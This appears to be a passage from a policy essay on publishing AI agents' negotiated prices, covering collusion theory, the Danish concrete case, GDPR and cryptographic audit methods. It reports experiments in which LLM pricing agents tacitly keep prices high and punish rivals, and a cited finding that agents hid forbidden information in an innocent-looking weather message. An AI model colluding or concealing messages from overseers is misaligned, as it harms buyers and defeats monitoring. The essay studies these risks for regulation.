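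Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, give the general rule. The high price can last if the value today of a dollar earned next month is at least (T/(T + D))^(1/n), where T is the monthly gain from cheating, D is the monthly loss from the price war, and n is the number of months before rivals respond. In the chair example, this threshold is 0.58 when the rival responds after one month, 0.84 after three and 0.91 after six. The suppliers value next month's dollar at 0.90 today, so the high price can last in the first two cases but not in the third.

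Rivals don't need to notice every price cut either. In another version of the model, they notice each cut only with some probability. With the same numbers, a one-in-six chance would be enough to deter the supplier, but a one-in-ten chance would not. Publishing a fairly small share of deals could therefore be enough to discourage discounts. But the model shows only that a high price can last once the suppliers have all arrived at it.

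Buyers can use published prices too. If they notice a price cut quickly, the supplier that makes it wins more orders, so suppliers are more tempted to cut. But informed buyers also make any price war fiercer, which discourages cuts. Overgaard and Møllgaard find that informing buyers can make price cuts either more or less likely overall.

Publishing prices has helped buyers in some markets. American regulators began publishing the prices of corporate bond trades in 2002. Dealers and investors had negotiated these prices privately, much as the chair agents did. Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2006) estimated that trading costs for the affected bonds fell by about half. Investors had struggled to tell whether a dealer's price was fair, and they had many dealers to choose from. Buyers gain less from published prices when they have only two or three suppliers to choose from.

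### The Danish concrete case

Denmark's competition authority learned this by accident. Ready-mixed concrete hardens within hours, so a building site can buy only from nearby plants, usually fewer than five. The producers published list prices but gave individual customers large confidential discounts, and the authority thought builders would get better deals if they could see what others paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoice prices from 18 plants in three regions and publish each plant's prices about once a quarter.

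*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that average prices for the two grades of concrete rose by 15–20% within a year of the first publication, while general inflation was 1–2%. The timing fits the theory well. The authority released its first figures on April 8, 1994, and between April and July the prices of four plants around the city of Aarhus rose by 20–25%. Those plants' prices had differed from their average by as much as 30%, but by the end of the period they differed by about 2–4%, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

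Albaek and colleagues considered several other explanations:

- *A building boom.* Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994. But it remained below its 1991 level.
- *A shortage of capacity.* In 1987 the industry had produced over 50% more than it did in 1994, while using about 41% of its production capacity and 62% of its delivery capacity.
- *Higher costs.* Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement became cheaper.

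A boom might have pushed prices up somewhat, but it wouldn't explain why neighboring plants began charging almost the same amount.

Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 and no region without published prices for comparison. The Aarhus region made up about 70% of the national index, and prices elsewhere rose much less. They suggest this may be because the figures covered only half the plants around Copenhagen, and because plants in the north had few competitors to begin with. Both explanations are plausible, but the well-known 15–20% increase still comes largely from one area.

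The authority stopped publishing the prices in 1996. It acknowledged that the gap between list prices and actual prices had narrowed only because actual prices had gone up. Albaek and colleagues also cite two studies which concluded that the cost of shipping grain rose after Congress made American railroads disclose their contract terms.

The Danish producers had to wait about three months for each set of figures. An AI agent could check a public database of chair deals every minute and respond to a competitor's discount before the next customer asked for a quote.

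### Do pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high?

Experiments suggest that software can sometimes sustain high prices without being told to. Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which actions work best. The programs learned to charge more than competing sellers normally would, and to punish a rival that cut its price. But *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that such programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them.

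Language models don't need the long training because they already contain a good deal of knowledge about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer asked models to set prices for competing firms and seek long-run profit. The agents settled on high prices, and some wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that this result depends on the sellers being alike. When two agents running on DeepSeek-R1 both aimed for long-run profit, prices rose 22% above the competitive level. The increase was 10% when one aimed only for immediate profit, and 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. With three sellers, prices were 36% above the competitive level, but with five, only 3%. Giving one seller a smaller model than the other made little difference, because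 the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

The newest experiments complicate the picture. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, first tested pairs of conventional learning programs in a market where the cheapest seller wins every order. Most ended up charging close to cost. Agents based on language models kept prices high in the same market if they set a price every round and saw a full history of their rival's prices. Buyers then received only 15% of the total gains from trade, compared with 95% when the agents saw only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing less often.

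In a second market, where the sellers' products differed, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved how far prices exceeded the competitive level. This is the most relevant result for a publication rule, though it comes from five runs that varied widely.

Hiding prices didn't always bring back competition. In one test, an agent that couldn't see its rival's price kept its own price high in response to continued sales. The average price was lower than when both agents could see each other's prices, but still far above the competitive level. Adding sellers didn't reliably help either. In a single run, four agents of the same kind settled at the highest price allowed, which doesn't fit well with Keppo and colleagues' finding about larger groups.

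None of these experiments closely resembles the chair order. The agents posted prices to simulated customers who couldn't bargain, whereas a buying agent could ask ten suppliers for private quotes and use each one to push down the next. Private haggling might therefore make collusion harder. Publishing what the agents said would remove some of that protection, because a supplier that gave one customer a discount would expect every rival to see it.

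### What competition authorities say

Authorities are worried about AI collusion, but have acted mostly on older and simpler problems. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) describes four routes to collusion in *AI and collusion* (2026). Companies can agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement, as two online poster sellers did in a case the CMA decided in 2016. They can also pass confidential information through a shared pricing service, or use software that responds predictably to rivals. Finally, advanced AI agents might learn to coordinate by themselves.

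The CMA says experts have not reached an overall consensus on algorithmic collusion. It advises companies not to let competitors' confidential information influence their prices, even through a supplier's software, and to consider telling AI models explicitly not to collude. It also screens markets for algorithmic collusion and offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels. In March 2026 it began investigating whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law*.

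The Autorité de la concurrence is less worried for now about agents that negotiate. Companies told it that collusion would become a risk if agents set prices for sellers and negotiated for buyers. It concluded in July 2026 that agents still did too little of this for algorithmic cartels to be likely. But that judgment could quickly become outdated if ordinary companies adopt agents that negotiate.

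Proving that agents have broken the law is a separate problem. American and British cartel laws generally require an agreement or contact between companies, so two agents that independently learn to keep prices high may not break either. The CMA can sometimes deal with such a market through a broader investigation that doesn't require proof of an agreement. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, suggests that authorities may have to examine how companies designed and supervised their software, as well as looking for evidence of intent.

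Agents' instructions and written reasoning can help with this but aren't enough. Bichler and colleagues found that the same model could produce low or high prices depending on what information it received and how often it acted. They conclude that regulators need the sequence of prices in individual transactions. The CMA also cites research in which agents that had been told not to share sensitive information hid it in an innocent-looking message about the weather.

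A regulator could collect the price, quantity and date of each deal without publishing them or taking the agents' full conversations. It could then look for suspicious patterns without showing suppliers each other's discounts. It would also create a valuable central database, which would raise the same security worries as the Consolidated Audit Trail for American share trading.

### Personal data and stored conversations

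The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people, not companies. It usually doesn't cover the price of the chairs, but it does cover the purchasing manager's name, her login and the time of her approval. A shopper's agent would reveal far more personal information. Someone buying a mattress might tell the agent about a bad back, a divorce or a limited budget, and the agent might repeat some of this to the seller.

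Under the GDPR's principle of *data minimization*, an organization may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under *storage limitation*, it may not keep data in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires. The regulation sets no general time limit, so each organization has to justify how long it keeps the data.

These principles conflict with the wish to save everything in case it becomes evidence. A law requiring companies to keep agents' conversations would give them a legal basis for doing so, but European courts could still strike it down if it went further than necessary. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by setting different retention periods for different parts of the record. Companies might need to keep the signed terms for several years, but could delete the shopper's remarks about a bad back after a few months unless a dispute had begun.

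The GDPR also gives people a right to see the data a company holds about them. A shopper could use this right to ask a seller for its record of the agents' conversation, though the seller could withhold some details to protect trade secrets. The chair buyer is a company, so it has no such right.

Critics of record-keeping also object that stored conversations attract thieves, as telephone companies' call records attracted Salt Typhoon. A retention rule would increase this danger, which already exists because a supplier has its agent's messages. If the supplier handles the same number of orders every month, keeping conversations for six years exposes 12 times as many as keeping them for six months.

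Courts can also widen access in ways users don't expect. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The duty to save new ones ended that September, but the court later made OpenAI give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Removing names doesn't always protect people, since they may describe their jobs, illnesses and families in the text.

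The law protects trade secrets only while they remain secret, so a supplier's $120 minimum loses that protection once someone publishes it. Courts often keep such information secret by letting only the other side's lawyers and experts see a document. That works reasonably well in a lawsuit over millions of dollars, but it costs too much for a dispute over one chair.

### Ways to show less

Companies and regulators can reduce these conflicts by controlling when readers see the records and how much they see. There are several ways to do this, and a law could combine them.

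Under one arrangement, each company keeps its own log. When a deal ends, it sends an outside service only the log's final hash, a short code that reveals later changes, and the service records the time. In a dispute, the other side checks the log against that hash. The service doesn't see the terms, but it can see how many deals the company makes and when, unless the company sends one hash for a whole day's business. Two companies that are both breaking the law can still submit the hash of a false conversation, and a company can destroy its log, which leaves the court with a hash it can't use.

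**The supplier could reveal one entry after a dispute or a legal order.** A court may need the supplier's $149 quote but not the rest of the conversation. The supplier's software can combine each of the eight entries in the chair order's log with a different random number and hash the result. It then hashes the eight codes in pairs to make four, then two, then one, forming a Merkle tree, and files only the final code.

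To prove what it quoted, the supplier gives the court that entry, its random number and three of the other hashes. The court repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches the code the supplier lodged. The random numbers prevent anyone from guessing entries from their hashes, as with the supplier's hidden minimum price. They also make deletion easier, because once the supplier destroys an entry and its random number, the remaining hash reveals practically nothing about the entry.

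The obvious weakness is that a party can disclose records selectively. The supplier could show that it offered a February 2 delivery and leave out a later message saying the date depended on the haulier, so a judge would need the power to demand the surrounding entries. Disclosure on demand also does little about wrongdoing that nobody suspects, including most tacit collusion.

**Auditors should be able to read a random sample.** The company submits hashes of its records before the auditor chooses the sample, so it can't rewrite the chosen records afterwards. Suppose it handles 50,000 orders a year and its agent lied in 1% of them. If an auditor reads the conversations for 300 random orders, there is a 95% chance that at least one contains a lie, and the other 49,700 conversations stay private.

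Sampling is poor at finding rare misconduct. If the agent lied in only five of the 50,000 orders, the same sample would have about a 3% chance of including one, even if one of the lies had cost a customer a large sum. The auditor could also check all the largest orders, but it might still miss a pattern that shows up only across several companies. It would also still see personal data and trade secrets in the orders it read.

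**Records could be published late, or only as averages.** In the two-supplier example, a secret discount would become worthwhile only if publication came at least about six months after the deal. The Danish figures were only about three months old. The right delay depends on the market, and would be longer if suppliers were more patient. A settlement the US Justice Department proposed in November 2025 would allow RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, to train its models on landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old. Old prices are safer to publish but less useful to a buyer who needs chairs this week.

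Averages hide individual discounts only if enough companies contribute. If two suppliers sold equal numbers at an average price of $140, the one that charged $142 can work out that the other charged $138. Until 2023, American antitrust agencies would normally accept a survey in health care if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed, with none making up more than a quarter of any figure. The agencies withdrew this guidance partly because modern software can extract more from such data.

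Companies can also use an average to decide what to charge, which can push prices up even if they don't know any particular rival's prices. According to the law firm Schjødt, an AI assistant from the accounting company Visma Dinero in Denmark compared each customer's finances, including hourly wages and profit margins, with anonymous averages for its industry and region. Visma Dinero's chief executive said the assistant could, or soon would, advise a Copenhagen carpenter who charged 10% less than average to consider charging more. According to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Visma Dinero's AI assistant had potential to harm competition in multiple markets* (2026), the company had marketed the tool as drawing on data from 99,000 other businesses. The company disabled the feature after the authority intervened.

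**Prove that an agent followed a rule without showing the data.** The purchasing manager might want to show an auditor that her agent paid no more than $150 a chair, without revealing that it paid $142. Repeated hashing offers a simple way to do this:

1. The supplier's software works out that $142 is $58 below $200, a fixed reference point. It picks a long random number, hashes it 58 times in a row and signs the result. It then gives the buyer the random number and the signed result.
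2. The limit of $150 is $50 below $200. The buyer's software hashes the random number eight times and gives the auditor that code, along with the supplier's signed result.
3. The auditor hashes the code another 50 times. If the answer matches the signed result, the price was at least $50 below $200, so it was no more than $150.

The auditor can't tell how many times the buyer had already hashed the number, so the auditor doesn't learn the exact price. If the price had been $155, the supplier would have hashed the number only 45 times, and the buyer would have needed to reverse a hash, which nobody knows how to do in practice. More advanced methods, called zero-knowledge proofs, can handle much more complicated rules, and some don't rely on the supplier to sign an honest figure.

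Repeated proofs can reveal the secret. If the auditor also asked for proof that the price was no more than $145, and then $142, it would soon know nearly as much as if it had read the contract. The buyer and supplier could also agree to sign a false price. Proofs work best for rules that software can check by calculation. A proof can show that $142 is below $150, but not that the supplier's agent was honest when it wrote that it couldn't go any lower, unless the supplier had recorded its true minimum beforehand.
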